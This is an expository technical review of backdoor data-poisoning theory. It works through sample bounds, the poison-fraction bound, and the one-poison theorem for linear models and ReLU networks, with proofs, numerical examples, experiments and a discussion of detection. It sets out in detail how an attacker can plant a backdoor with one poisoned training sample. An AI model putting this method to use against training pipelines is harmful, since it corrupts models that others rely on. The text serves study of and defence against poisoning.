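For 784-pixel images, a 1% error and a 5% chance of failure, the expression gives (785 + 3)/0.01 = 78,800 samples, up to a constant factor. That is more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. If the attacker accepts a 10% error, the number falls to 7,880. For data with only 10 features and a 1% error, it is about 1,400.

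Manoj and Blum don't prove that an attacker needs this many samples. The number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can become very small as the dataset grows. Their result requires a certain number of poisoned samples rather than a fraction of the dataset, although Peinemann and colleagues list it in their introduction among results that require a large or constant fraction.

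The general theorem assumes that the attacker knows the clean distribution and the correct labelling rule. For linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum also show that a random trigger can work without this knowledge. If the data occupy $s$ of $d$ dimensions, only about $\sqrt{s/d}$ of a random vector's length lies in them. With $s = 20$ and $d = 10{,}000$, that is about 4.5%, so the trigger hardly affects the features that determine the true label. The attacker still needs ordinary examples to add the trigger to, and the number of poisoned samples is of the same order as before.

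Spare capacity is not always enough to plant a backdoor if the learner restricts the weights. Suppose clean inputs must score at least 1 or at most −1, depending on their label. A trigger then has to move some inputs from −1 or below to at least 1, which requires the length of the weight vector times the length of the trigger to be at least 2. If the learner limits the weight vector to a length of 10, a trigger shorter than 0.2 can't move the scores that far. With enough poisoned samples, training can't fit all the data, and the remaining errors may alert the learner.

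### A bound that depends on the poison fraction

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, asked how well a backdoor works for a given poison fraction $\rho$. In their setting, the attacker shifts a random fraction $\rho$ of the training inputs by a fixed trigger vector and gives them all the same label. They measure success by the risk, which is the average loss when one compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct ones. On triggered inputs, the "correct" label is the attacker's. They prove that, for a long enough trigger,

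$$r_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{r_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $r_{\text{trig}}$ is the risk on triggered inputs, and $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the risk on the mixture of clean and triggered inputs the model learned from. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. The overlap $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction.

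Overlap is a problem for the attacker because a model can't answer both a clean and a triggered input correctly if they look the same. The attacker can reduce the overlap by using a longer trigger or choosing a direction in which the clean data vary little. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. For a trigger of length 8, $h$ is about 25% in the first direction and 0.5% in the second.

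For normally distributed data, Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the data vary least. The trigger's squared length must then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works. They tested the effect of the trigger's direction using simulated data with two features and a poison fraction of 20%. The backdoor worked best in the low-variance direction, but this direction was also at right angles to the line between the two classes, so the experiment doesn't show which property helped.

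These results apply to a fixed poison fraction as the dataset grows. They also use a weak definition of a working attack, under which the risk on triggered inputs may be any constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean inputs. As Peinemann and colleagues note, the constant could be so large that the guarantee means little for a real dataset.

### Why the bound fails for a single sample

The factor $1/\rho$ comes from averaging. A fraction $\rho$ of the mixture consists of triggered inputs, so their average loss, multiplied by $\rho$, can't exceed the average loss over the whole mixture. Dividing by $\rho$ gives the first term of the bound. If the average loss over the mixture is 0.01 and 10% of the samples are poisoned, the average loss over triggered inputs is at most 0.1. With one poisoned sample among 10,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 100, which is uninformative because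 the squared error between two probabilities never exceeds 1.

More data doesn't help. For several common methods, including nearest neighbours, the risk under squared error typically shrinks like $n^{-2/(p+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $p$ the number of input features. Dividing by $\rho = 1/n$ gives $n^{p/(p+2)}$, which grows with $n$, for example like $n^{5/6}$ with ten features.

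A model that is perfect on clean inputs and wrong on every triggered one would have an average loss of only $1/n$ over the mixture. A low average therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the backdoor. But the bound is an upper limit on the attacker's error, so one sample might still be enough.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues left open when a backdoor can succeed as the poisoned fraction of the training data shrinks toward zero. They conjectured that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning method, and gave the example of a classifier that takes a vote among the $k$ nearest training samples. A single poisoned sample decides the label of every input closest to it if $k = 1$, but the other four neighbours can outvote it if $k = 5$. Peinemann and colleagues later proved that one poisoned sample can be enough for linear models and some ReLU networks, even if the attacker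 doesn't know the individual training samples.

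## The one-poison theorem for linear models

*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* proves the one-poison hypothesis for linear classification and linear regression. The hypothesis is a broader conjecture that one poisoned sample can plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model, even if the attacker knows little about the training data. The backdoor should work on every triggered input and do no significant harm to the model's ordinary task. Peinemann and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in January and August 2026.

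Hoang's omniscient attacker cancels the exact sum of the clean gradients. An attacker who hasn't seen the data can't compute that sum, but can bound its size in one direction and give the poisoned sample a large enough norm to outweigh it. The proofs below follow the August 2026 version.

### What the attacker knows

A linear classifier has one weight for each input feature. It gives an input $x$ the score $f^\top x$, where $f$ is the vector of weights, and predicts the label 1 if the score is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

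$$L(f) = \tfrac12\|f\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f^\top x_i).$$

The sum is the hinge loss. A sample adds nothing to it if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise adds the shortfall. The regularisation term $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$ keeps the weights small. A larger $C$ gives more importance to fitting the data.

The attacker knows the type of model, the training method and four numbers:

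- $R$, the data radius, which no clean sample exceeds in length
- $n$, the number of clean samples
- $C$, the regularisation parameter
- $B$, a bound on the trained model's output, so that every clean input scores between $-B$ and $B$

The attacker needs only rough values of $n$, $R$, $B$ and $C$. If the attacker overestimates $n$, $R$ or $B$, or underestimates $C$, the attack still works but uses a longer poisoned sample or patch than necessary.

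The attacker can calculate a value for $B$ from $n$, $R$ and $C$. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of $C$ on each sample, and the trained model's total loss can't be higher. Therefore $\tfrac12\|f\|^2 \le C(n+1)$, and every clean input scores between $-R\sqrt{2C(n+1)}$ and $R\sqrt{2C(n+1)}$. For 1,000 samples with $R = C = 1$, this gives $B \approx 45$. The true range of scores is often much smaller.

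In the first version of the paper, the attacker picked a direction and had to know the mean and variance of the clean data's total length along it. The August 2026 version uses a random direction instead.

### A random direction is nearly orthogonal to the data

The attacker draws a random direction independently of the data, places the poisoned sample $x_p$ along it at distance $r$ from the origin, and labels the sample 1.

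In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is almost at right angles to any given vector. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) gives the distribution of the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one. In three dimensions, the cosine is uniform between −1 and 1, so close alignment is common. In $d$ dimensions, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, which is 1/28, or about 0.036, for images with 784 pixels.

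The attacker needs this to hold for all $n$ clean samples at once. Let $q$ be the probability that the cosine with one given sample is at least $\tau$ in size. The probability that this happens for any of the $n$ samples is at most $nq$. Peinemann and colleagues prove a very similar bound, in which all the cosines stay below $\tau$ with a probability of at least

$$(1-q)^n = \Big(I_{\tau^2}\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\big)\Big)^n,$$

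where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that most statistics software can compute.

If all the cosines are below $\tau$, then every clean sample satisfies

$$|x_i^\top x_p| \le \tau R r.$$

This inequality is all that the rest of the proof needs to know about the clean data.

### Why training has to fit the poisoned sample

The theorem states that if

$$r > \tfrac12\Big(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\Big),$$

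then the trained classifier gives the poisoned sample a score of at least 1. The proof is by contradiction.

The hinge loss has a kink where a sample's score is exactly 1 on the correct side, so it has no single slope there. A subgradient at such a point is any slope between those on the two sides. A convex function such as $L$ reaches its minimum only where zero is a subgradient.

Suppose that $f$ minimises $L$ on the poisoned dataset but $f^\top x_p < 1$. The poisoned sample then still has a positive loss and contributes $-Cx_p$ to every subgradient $g$:

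$$g = f - C\sum_{i=1}^n s_i y_i x_i - C x_p.$$

The number $s_i$ is 1 if clean sample $i$ still has a positive loss, 0 if it is past the kink, and something in between if it is exactly at the kink. Now take the inner product with $x_p$:

$$g^\top x_p = f^\top x_p - C\sum_{i=1}^n s_i y_i x_i^\top x_p - Cr^2.$$

The first term is below 1 by assumption. Each of the $n$ terms in the sum is at most $\tau Rr$ in size. Therefore

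$$g^\top x_p < 1 + Cn\tau R r - Cr^2.$$

The right-hand side is negative exactly when

$$r^2 - n\tau R r - \frac1C > 0,$$

and solving this quadratic inequality gives the condition on $r$ above. So $g^\top x_p$ is negative for every subgradient, which means that no subgradient is zero and $f$ is not a minimum after all. The trained classifier must therefore satisfy $f^\top x_p \ge 1$.

This works because the poisoned sample's influence grows with $r^2$, while the resistance from the clean samples grows only with $r$, so a long enough poisoned sample always outweighs them.

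Many programs, including LIBLINEAR, train linear classifiers by solving a related problem, the dual, in which the weights are a combination of the samples, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Peinemann and colleagues show that the theorem still holds, because both problems have the same solution. The dual also gives a shorter proof. Any sample with a positive loss has the largest possible coefficient, $C$. If the poisoned sample had a positive loss, its score would therefore be at least $Cr^2 - Cn\tau Rr$, which is more than 1 under the condition on $r$. But a score above 1 means zero loss, which is again a contradiction.

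### Turning the fitted sample into a backdoor

So far the attacker has only made the model classify one strange sample as 1. To change the label of another input $x$, the attacker adds $B$ copies of the poisoned sample to it:

$$\text{patch}(x) = x + Bx_p.$$

Because the model is linear, the scores add up:

$$f^\top \text{patch}(x) = f^\top x + B f^\top x_p \ge -B + B = 0.$$

Suppose that $B = 3$ and an input has a score of −2.5. The patch adds at least 3, so the new score is at least 0.5 and the label changes to 1. The same patch works for every clean input, and the attacker needs neither the trained weights nor the input's original score. The guarantee can fail only if a clean sample happens to lie too close to the randomly chosen direction.

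### How long the poisoned sample has to be

Take 1,000 clean samples with 784 features and $R = C = 1$, and allow a failure probability of 1%. Each sample may then exceed $\tau$ with a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to 4.42 standard deviations, so $\tau \approx 4.42/28 \approx 0.158$. (The exact distribution gives 0.157.) The condition becomes

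$$r > \tfrac12\Big(158 + \sqrt{158^2 + 4}\Big) \approx 158.$$

The poisoned sample has to be about 158 times as long as the longest clean sample, and the patch is $B$ times longer still.

With $\tau = 1$, the inequality $|x_i^\top x_p| \le \tau Rr$ holds for any direction, so a sample slightly more than 1,000 times the data radius always works. Choosing a random direction reduces the required size by only a factor of about six.

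The bound is large because it covers the worst case, in which all 1,000 clean samples still have a positive loss, each has the largest allowed cosine, and every contribution opposes the poisoned sample's. A typical cosine is 0.036 rather than 0.158, and many contributions have the opposite sign. If the signs were random, the 1,000 contributions would add up to only about $\sqrt{1{,}000}/28 \approx 1.1$ instead of 158, and a poisoned sample of length 1.7 would be enough. Real samples resemble each other, so their contributions cancel less completely, but much shorter poisoned samples than the theorem requires may well succeed.

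In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) reach a similar conclusion from an average-case analysis of linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes. They found that the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of one class, so with 100 times fewer poisoned samples, the trigger must be ten times as strong. If this still held for a single sample, the required strength would grow like $\sqrt n$, while Peinemann and colleagues' bound grows at least in proportion to $n$. The comparison is rough because Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, a squared-error loss and the same trigger strength in training and in use. In their model, the success rate also has a ceiling below 100%, however strong the trigger.

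### Directions that the clean data don't use

The required length falls sharply if the attacker knows an unused direction, in which the clean data have zero mean and zero variance. All the products $x_i^\top x_p$ are then zero, and the condition shrinks to

$$r > \frac{1}{\sqrt C}.$$

With $C = 1$, any length above 1 is enough, however many clean samples there are. The attack can't fail by chance, because the attacker no longer relies on a random direction.

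Suppose that 18 pixels near the edge are black (0) in every clean image. The attacker adds one image in which these pixels have the value 1/3 and all other pixels are black. Its length is $\sqrt{18/9} \approx 1.41$. If $B = 3$, the patch adds three times this image, which turns the 18 pixels white. Both the poisoned image and the triggered inputs have valid pixel values. The poisoned image is also quite short, shorter than an ordinary image with only three white pixels.

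In an unused direction, the poisoned sample doesn't change the model's predictions on clean inputs at all. To prove this, let $u$ be the unit vector in the direction of $x_p$, and split the weights into a part $a$ at right angles to $u$ and a part along $u$:

$$f = a + bu, \qquad \|f\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + b^2.$$

Clean samples have no component along $u$, so $f^\top x_i = a^\top x_i$. The poisoned sample has no other component, so $f^\top x_p = br$. The training objective therefore separates into two independent problems:

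$$\min_a\Big[\tfrac12\|a\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, 1 - y_i a^\top x_i)\Big] + \min_b\Big[\tfrac12 b^2 + C\max(0, 1 - br)\Big].$$

The first problem is the original training problem, except that $a$ must be at right angles to $u$. This restriction makes no difference. A component along $u$ would leave all the clean scores unchanged and only increase the regularisation term, so the clean model $f_{\text{cl}}$ doesn't have one. Hence $a = f_{\text{cl}}$, and for every clean input

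$$f^\top x = a^\top x = f_{\text{cl}}^\top x.$$

Peinemann and colleagues call this functional equivalence. The same argument works for regression, with squared errors in place of the hinge loss. They also tested the equivalence by adding to their datasets a feature that was 0 in every clean sample. On 100 random test inputs, the predictions of the clean and poisoned models agreed to two decimal places in every setting.

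Unlike the earlier result by Wang, Kundu and colleagues on such directions, this argument is exact for a dataset of any size with one poisoned sample. But it assumes that the model has no constant term. Many programs add a constant to every score and fit it to all the samples, including the poisoned one, so clean predictions could shift slightly.

Testing on clean inputs cannot reveal a backdoor that leaves all clean predictions unchanged. A defender who inspects the weights could still find it, because the poisoned model has a nonzero weight in the unused direction, where the clean model's weight is exactly zero.

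The first version of the theorem covers data that vary a little in every direction, as real data often do. It uses the same condition on $r$ but replaces $n\tau R$ with a bound on the clean samples' total length along the chosen direction. If that total is at most 1 and $C = 1$, a poisoned sample longer than 1.62 is enough. An attacker who can find a direction with little variation therefore does much better than one who picks a direction at random.

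### A longer sample can make a weaker backdoor

The second problem in the split above has a simple solution:

$$b = \min\Big(Cr,\ \frac1r\Big).$$

This is the weight the model learns in the trigger's direction. It grows with $r$ up to $r = 1/\sqrt C$ and then falls. It falls because training stops raising the poisoned sample's score once it reaches 1, and a longer sample reaches 1 with a smaller weight. To add $B$ to an input's score, the patch needs length $B/b$. With $C = 1$ and $B = 3$, a poisoned sample of length 1 requires a patch of length 3, and a poisoned sample of length 10 requires a patch of length 30. A poisoned sample shorter than the theorem's minimum also leaves a backdoor. A sample of length 0.5 produces a weight of 0.5, so a patch of length 6 adds the same 3 to the score.

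Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found the same pattern for a fixed poison fraction. They studied regularised linear models on two normally distributed classes, with about as many features as samples. The attacker could choose the trigger's strength $\alpha$ in training, but its strength in use was fixed, like the size of a sticker on a stop sign. For squared error, they proved that the model's weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

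$$\frac{A\alpha}{D + E\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $D$ and $E$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. The weight peaks at a finite strength and then declines towards zero. When few samples are poisoned, the peak is at a strength roughly proportional to one over the square root of the poison fraction. They also proved that the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least.

Flynn and colleagues also found this pattern in a nonlinear model, the convolutional network ResNet-18, which they trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5% of the samples poisoned. Attack success rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger, while clean accuracy kept increasing.

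Peinemann and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the patch grow with the poisoned sample, and their guarantee of complete success depends on this. An attacker who can make only small changes to an input can't use a patch that is hundreds of times as long as an ordinary sample.

### The version for regression

For linear regression, training minimises $\tfrac12\|f\|^2 + C\sum_i(y_i - f^\top x_i)^2$. Both the labels and the model's outputs on clean inputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. The attacker wants every triggered input to produce $B$, and labels the poisoned sample $B$.

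Regularisation keeps the model from fitting the poisoned sample exactly, so the theorem allows a shortfall of $\varphi$, a number between 0 and 1. It states that $f^\top x_p \ge B - \varphi$ if

$$r > \frac1\varphi\Big(Bn\tau R + \sqrt{B^2n^2\tau^2R^2 + \varphi(B-\varphi)/C}\Big).$$

The proof again starts from the opposite assumption, $f^\top x_p < B - \varphi$. Each clean sample's error, $f^\top x_i - y_i$, is at most $2B$ in size. The inner product of the gradient $g$ with the poisoned sample then satisfies

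$$g^\top x_p < (B-\varphi) + 4CBn\tau Rr - 2C\varphi r^2.$$

For a large enough $r$, the right-hand side is negative, so the gradient can't be zero. Peinemann and colleagues leave out a factor of 2 when they differentiate the squared error, but their bound on $r$ is still sufficient because the correct factor makes the requirement slightly weaker.

With $B = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$ as before, the poisoned sample's length has to be about 630 times the data radius. In an unused direction, a length above 1 is again enough.

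To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned sample that depends on the input:

$$\text{patch}(x) = x + \frac{B - f^\top x}{f^\top x_p}\,x_p.$$

The added part contributes exactly $B - f^\top x$ to the output, so the total is $B$. But the attacker has to know both $f^\top x$ and $f^\top x_p$, and can find them only by querying the trained model. This takes one query on the poisoned sample, whose result can be reused, and one on each new input. An attacker targeting a classifier doesn't need these exact values, because any positive score produces the attacker's label, whereas adding too much in regression gives the wrong number.

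### The effect on clean inputs

When the clean data do vary along the poisoned direction, the two models are no longer identical. Peinemann and colleagues use the theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues to limit the damage. They model the training data as a mixture in which each sample is the poisoned one with probability $1/n$ and otherwise comes from the clean distribution. Let $r_{\text{cl}}$ be the model's average loss on clean inputs and $r_{\text{poi}}$ its average loss on the mixture. Both compare the model's predictions with those of the best possible predictor for the data in question. The bound is

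$$r_{\text{cl}} \le \frac{1}{1 - 1/n}\, r_{\text{poi}}.$$

The factor comes from the same averaging argument as the $1/\rho$ in the bound for triggered inputs, but it is close to 1 because clean inputs make up almost the whole mixture. For 1,000 samples it is 1.001, compared with 1,000 for triggered inputs.

The original bound by Wang, Kundu and colleagues has a second term, for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. That term is zero here because the best predictors for the clean data and for the mixture differ only at the single point $x_p$, and a clean input has zero probability of being that point, at least when the attacker chooses the direction at random.

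Under this model, a dataset of $n$ samples has about a 37% chance of containing no poison. Peinemann and colleagues therefore suggest raising the share slightly, to $k/n$. With $k = 5$, the chance of at least one poisoned sample is 99.3%, and the factor for 1,000 samples is still only 1.005.

The bound's weakness is that it doesn't establish how large $r_{\text{poi}}$ is. If the poisoned sample made the classifier wrong on 30% of clean inputs, the classifier's loss on the mixture would be just as high and the inequality would still hold. Peinemann and colleagues expect $r_{\text{poi}}$ to be small when the training algorithm is good, since only one sample has changed. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

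For the linear classifier, a direct comparison gives a more concrete limit. On the poisoned dataset, the poisoned model's training objective can't be higher than the clean model's, because training minimises it. The objective on the clean samples alone therefore rises by at most

$$C\max(0,\ 1 - f_{\text{cl}}^\top x_p).$$

If $C = 1$ and the clean model gives the poisoned sample a score of −4, the total rises by at most 5, or 0.005 per sample in a set of 1,000. The limit is weaker for a very long poisoned sample, because the clean model may give it a score far below zero. The limit also applies to the training data, not to new inputs.

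Seddik and Seddik's results support the expectation that poisoning does little harm to clean accuracy. In their model, for a trigger of fixed strength, the change in clean accuracy is of order $\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the poison fraction, so halving the fraction cuts the loss of accuracy to about a quarter.

### Experiments

In the first version of the paper, Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets. The two classification tasks were detecting spam from word counts (Spambase) and detecting fraudulent websites (Phishing). The two regression tasks were estimating the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings (Parkinsons) and the age of abalone, a type of sea snail, from body measurements (Abalone). The researchers trained on half of each dataset plus one poisoned sample, and repeated everything with five random splits.

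The poisoned sample lay in the direction in which the data varied least, with a length of 10 for classification and 1 for regression. The table shows average results for three of the datasets. The Parkinsons figures are mean squared errors, and for triggered inputs the error is measured against the attacker's chosen output.

| Dataset and measure | Clean inputs, clean model | Clean inputs, poisoned model | Triggered inputs, clean model | Triggered inputs, poisoned model |
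|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, accuracy or attack success rate | 82.89% | 81.81% | 18.33% | 100% |
| Phishing, accuracy or attack success rate | 92.47% | 92.37% | 0.02% | 100% |
| Parkinsons, squared error | 0.165 | 0.166 | 3.852 | 0.000 |

The backdoor worked on every triggered test input, including those from Abalone. The poisoned models were almost as accurate as the clean ones, and the largest drop in accuracy was about one percentage point, on Spambase.

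The clean model's 18.33% on triggered Spambase inputs is a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36.65, twice the mean. These figures would result if the patch already worked on about 92% of inputs in one run and on none in the other four. In that run, the clean model probably happened to have a large positive weight in the trigger's direction, so the attacker would hardly have needed to poison the data.

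The August 2026 version of the paper covers seven datasets, with ten runs each. The attack on linear models again succeeded on every triggered input. On Spambase and Parkinsons, the poisoned sample lay within the data radius, so its norm was no larger than the largest norm among the clean samples. A check on the norms of training samples would not have singled it out.

### From the theorem to a practical attack

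The experiments succeeded with much shorter poisoned samples than the theory requires. On Phishing, the data in the chosen direction had a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the values were roughly normal around zero, the lengths of 1,000 clean samples along that direction would add up to about 140. The first version of the theorem would then require a poisoned sample longer than 140 for a training set of that size, but a length of 10 was enough. The theorem requires more because it guarantees success for any dataset that meets its conditions, and ordinary datasets can be poisoned with a much shorter sample than the worst one.

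The attackers in these first experiments also had more information than the theorem assumes. Peinemann and colleagues found the direction of least variation by applying principal component analysis to each dataset. A real attacker could estimate that direction from similar public data, but a poor estimate would require a longer sample. An attacker without such data must use a random direction, for which the length that guarantees success is often unrealistic. An image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can't be longer than 28. If the longest ordinary image has a length of 10, a poisoned image can be at most 2.8 times the data radius, far below the 158 in the example above.

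Peinemann and colleagues argue that an attacker who changes only a few samples can plausibly blame measurement errors, but they don't study how easily a defender could detect the poisoned sample. A sample 158 times as long as any other would be obvious. The shorter ones in the experiments may also be detectable, although not by their length. On Spambase, the standard deviation in the chosen direction was 0.02, so a poisoned sample of length 10 lay 500 standard deviations from zero. Including the poisoned sample in the calculation would raise the standard deviation, but in a training set of 1,000 the sample would still be more than 30 standard deviations from zero.

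A direction is useful to the attacker because the data varies little along it, which also makes the poisoned sample stand out to a defender who measures distances relative to that variation. The defender can therefore search for the sample without knowing the trigger. But rare, legitimate samples can also be extreme in some direction, such as an email containing a word no other email uses. Nobody has yet measured how many such samples a defender would have to remove to be reasonably sure of catching the poisoned one.

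## The one-poison theorem for ReLU networks

In a linear model, a long poisoned sample wins because its influence on training grows with the square of its length, while the clean samples' resistance grows only in proportion to it. The August 2026 version of Peinemann and colleagues' paper extends this argument to ReLU networks of any depth. These networks have no bias terms, and the sign of their single output gives the label:

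$$a_0(x) = x, \qquad a_\ell(x) = \rho\big(M_\ell\, a_{\ell-1}(x)\big), \qquad f(x) = M_k\, a_{k-1}(x).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ReLU function and $M_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$. As before, the attacker draws a random unit vector $u$, places the poisoned sample at $x_p = ru$ and labels it 1.

For any positive number $c$, $\rho(cz) = c\,\rho(z)$. Without biases, multiplying the input by $c$ therefore multiplies the output of every layer by $c$, so

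$$f(cx) = c f(x).$$

Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous. This property helps the attacker twice, first in training and then in triggering the backdoor.

### How the prediction on the poisoned sample changes

The proof describes training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the squared-error loss $\tfrac12\sum_s (f(x_s) - y_s)^2$, the chain rule gives the rate at which the prediction on any input $x$ changes:

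$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x) = -\sum_s \big(f(x_s) - y_s\big)\,K(x, x_s), \qquad K(x, x_s) = \langle \nabla f(x), \nabla f(x_s)\rangle.$$

The gradients are with respect to the weights. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Hayase and Oh used to design their poisoned images. For a linear model, $K$ is the inner product of the two inputs.

In a ReLU network, making an input $r$ times as long doesn't change which neurons are active. It only multiplies their activations by $r$, and the gradient grows by the same factor. Therefore

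$$K(x_p, x_p) = r^2 K(u,u), \qquad K(x_p, x_i) = r\,K(u, x_i).$$

Suppose the prediction on the poisoned sample is still at most $1 - \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a small allowed shortfall, and that no clean sample's error exceeds $B$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x_p) \ \ge\ \varphi\, r^2 K(u,u) \;-\; r\, n B \max_i |K(u, x_i)|.$$

For a large enough $r$, the right-hand side is positive. The prediction then rises until it passes $1 - \varphi$, and it can't fall back below that value. Peinemann and colleagues' printed condition has $1 - \varphi$ where it should have $\varphi$, which makes the requirement too weak when $\varphi$ is below 0.5. Replacing that factor with $\varphi$ repairs the proof.

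But the weights change during training, and so does the kernel. The rest of the proof has to show that $K(u,u)$ stays large enough and each $K(u,x_i)$ stays small enough throughout. Both depend on the lengths of the vectors inside the network and the angles between them.

### Lengths and angles in a wide random layer

Before training, the weights are random. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, worked out what one such layer does to its inputs. If $G$ is a wide matrix of normally distributed weights with a variance of one over the layer's width, then

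$$\|\rho(Gx)\|^2 \approx \tfrac12\|x\|^2,$$

because ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero. Every vector shrinks by nearly the same factor, so a long poisoned sample stays long relative to the clean ones.

Angles change more. If two inputs meet at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between their outputs is approximately

$$\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

For inputs at right angles, this gives a cosine of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, or an angle of about 71 degrees. The outputs have no negative entries, so the angle between them can't exceed 90 degrees. Applying the formula again gives a cosine of 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three.

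Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in Giryes and colleagues' companion theorem about distances but confirmed the theorem about angles, which this proof uses.

A random direction therefore helps the attacker much less than in a linear model, because the poisoned sample is nearly orthogonal to the clean data only at the input. Even if the clean data doesn't use that direction at all, the first layer gives the poisoned sample features in common with every clean sample. Training on the poisoned sample can then change clean predictions, so the proof that they stay exactly the same doesn't carry over to networks.

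Peinemann and colleagues next allow for training. They write a layer's weights as $M = G + V$, where $V$ is the change since the start and can stretch no vector by more than a factor $\varepsilon$. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

$$\|\rho(Mx) - \rho(Gx)\| \le \|Vx\| \le \varepsilon\|x\|.$$

The original output is about 0.71 times as long as the input. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the output's length changes by at most 0.05 times the input's length, and the bound on the cosine loosens by about $5.7\varepsilon$, or 0.28.

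To apply these results layer after layer, the proof must also show that the data don't become too complicated along the way. It measures their complexity by the Gaussian mean width $\omega$, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions the data really occupy. Giryes and colleagues had a theorem of this kind, but it ignored training and needed inputs of length 1 at every layer. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - p$, a layer of width $m$ multiplies $\omega$ by at most

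$$1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln(1/p)}{m}}.$$

For 10,000 neurons, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 1% chance of failure, that is an increase of 9% per layer.

### How long the poisoned sample has to be

The theorem requires a very long poisoned sample. With 1,000 clean samples of 784 features each, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, errors of at most 1 and $\varphi = 0.5$, the poisoned sample must be more than 600,000 times as long as the longest clean sample, even if the weights barely move.

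Most of this comes from a shortcut in the proof. The kernel is a sum with one term per layer. Peinemann and colleagues count only the last layer's term for the poisoned sample's own influence, but every layer's term for the clean samples' resistance. With the initial weights they use, the first layer's term is proportional to the width of the hidden layer, so it dominates. Counting it for the poisoned sample too would lower the requirement in this example to about 630 data radii at the start of training. That is still a worst case, in which every clean sample resists as strongly as the bound allows.

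### Triggering the backdoor

The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding $\alpha x_p$ to an input $x$, with $\alpha$ large. To prove that this works, suppose that training has achieved $f(x_p) \ge 1 - \varphi > 0$ and that no input is longer than $R$. Suppose also that near $x_p$ the output changes at a limited rate, so that for every $z$ within a distance $\gamma$ of $x_p$,

$$|f(z) - f(x_p)| \le L\,\|z - x_p\|.$$

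This is a local Lipschitz bound. Homogeneity gives

$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = f\big(\alpha(x_p + x/\alpha)\big) = \alpha\, f(x_p + x/\alpha).$$

The point $x_p + x/\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$ away from $x_p$. If $\alpha \ge R/\gamma$, it lies within the distance $\gamma$, and the Lipschitz bound applies:

$$\alpha\, f(x_p + x/\alpha) \ \ge\ \alpha\Big(f(x_p) - \frac{LR}{\alpha}\Big) \ \ge\ \alpha(1-\varphi) - LR.$$

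The right-hand side is at least 0 if $\alpha \ge LR/(1-\varphi)$. The label is then 1 for every input $x$, which completes the proof.

With $R = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, for example, $\alpha = 4$ is enough if the Lipschitz bound holds up to a distance of 0.25. The network then gives the triggered input the same label it would give the poisoned sample with a quarter of the original input added. With $\alpha = 100$, that fraction falls to a hundredth. The trigger is so much larger than the input that the network in effect classifies the poisoned sample again. A small sticker on a stop sign works differently because it leaves most of the sign visible.

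This calculation works however $f(x_p)$ became positive. In a clean network without biases, adding a large enough multiple of any vector $z$ with $f(z) > 0$ moves every input to class 1. The sign of a clean network's output for a random direction is largely a matter of chance, while the poisoned sample guarantees a positive output for the attacker's chosen direction. But an attacker who could query the clean network and add vectors of any length could search for a suitable direction without poisoning anything.

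### Experiments on three datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on networks with three or five hidden layers. They turned each dataset into a two-label task, added one poisoned sample and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. One of the datasets, Covertype, contains map-based measurements for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training samples | Neurons in each hidden layer | Passes over the data |
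|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | 1,000 | 512, 256, 64 | 10 |
| Covertype | Even- or odd-numbered cover type | About 50,000 | 512, 256, 64 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vehicle or animal | 50,000 | 2,048, 1,024, 512, 256, 64 | 15 |

The backdoor worked on every triggered test input in all three datasets. Peinemann and colleagues report no significant increase in errors on clean inputs, although clean performance fell modestly in some tests. The poison fraction on CIFAR-10 was 0.002%.

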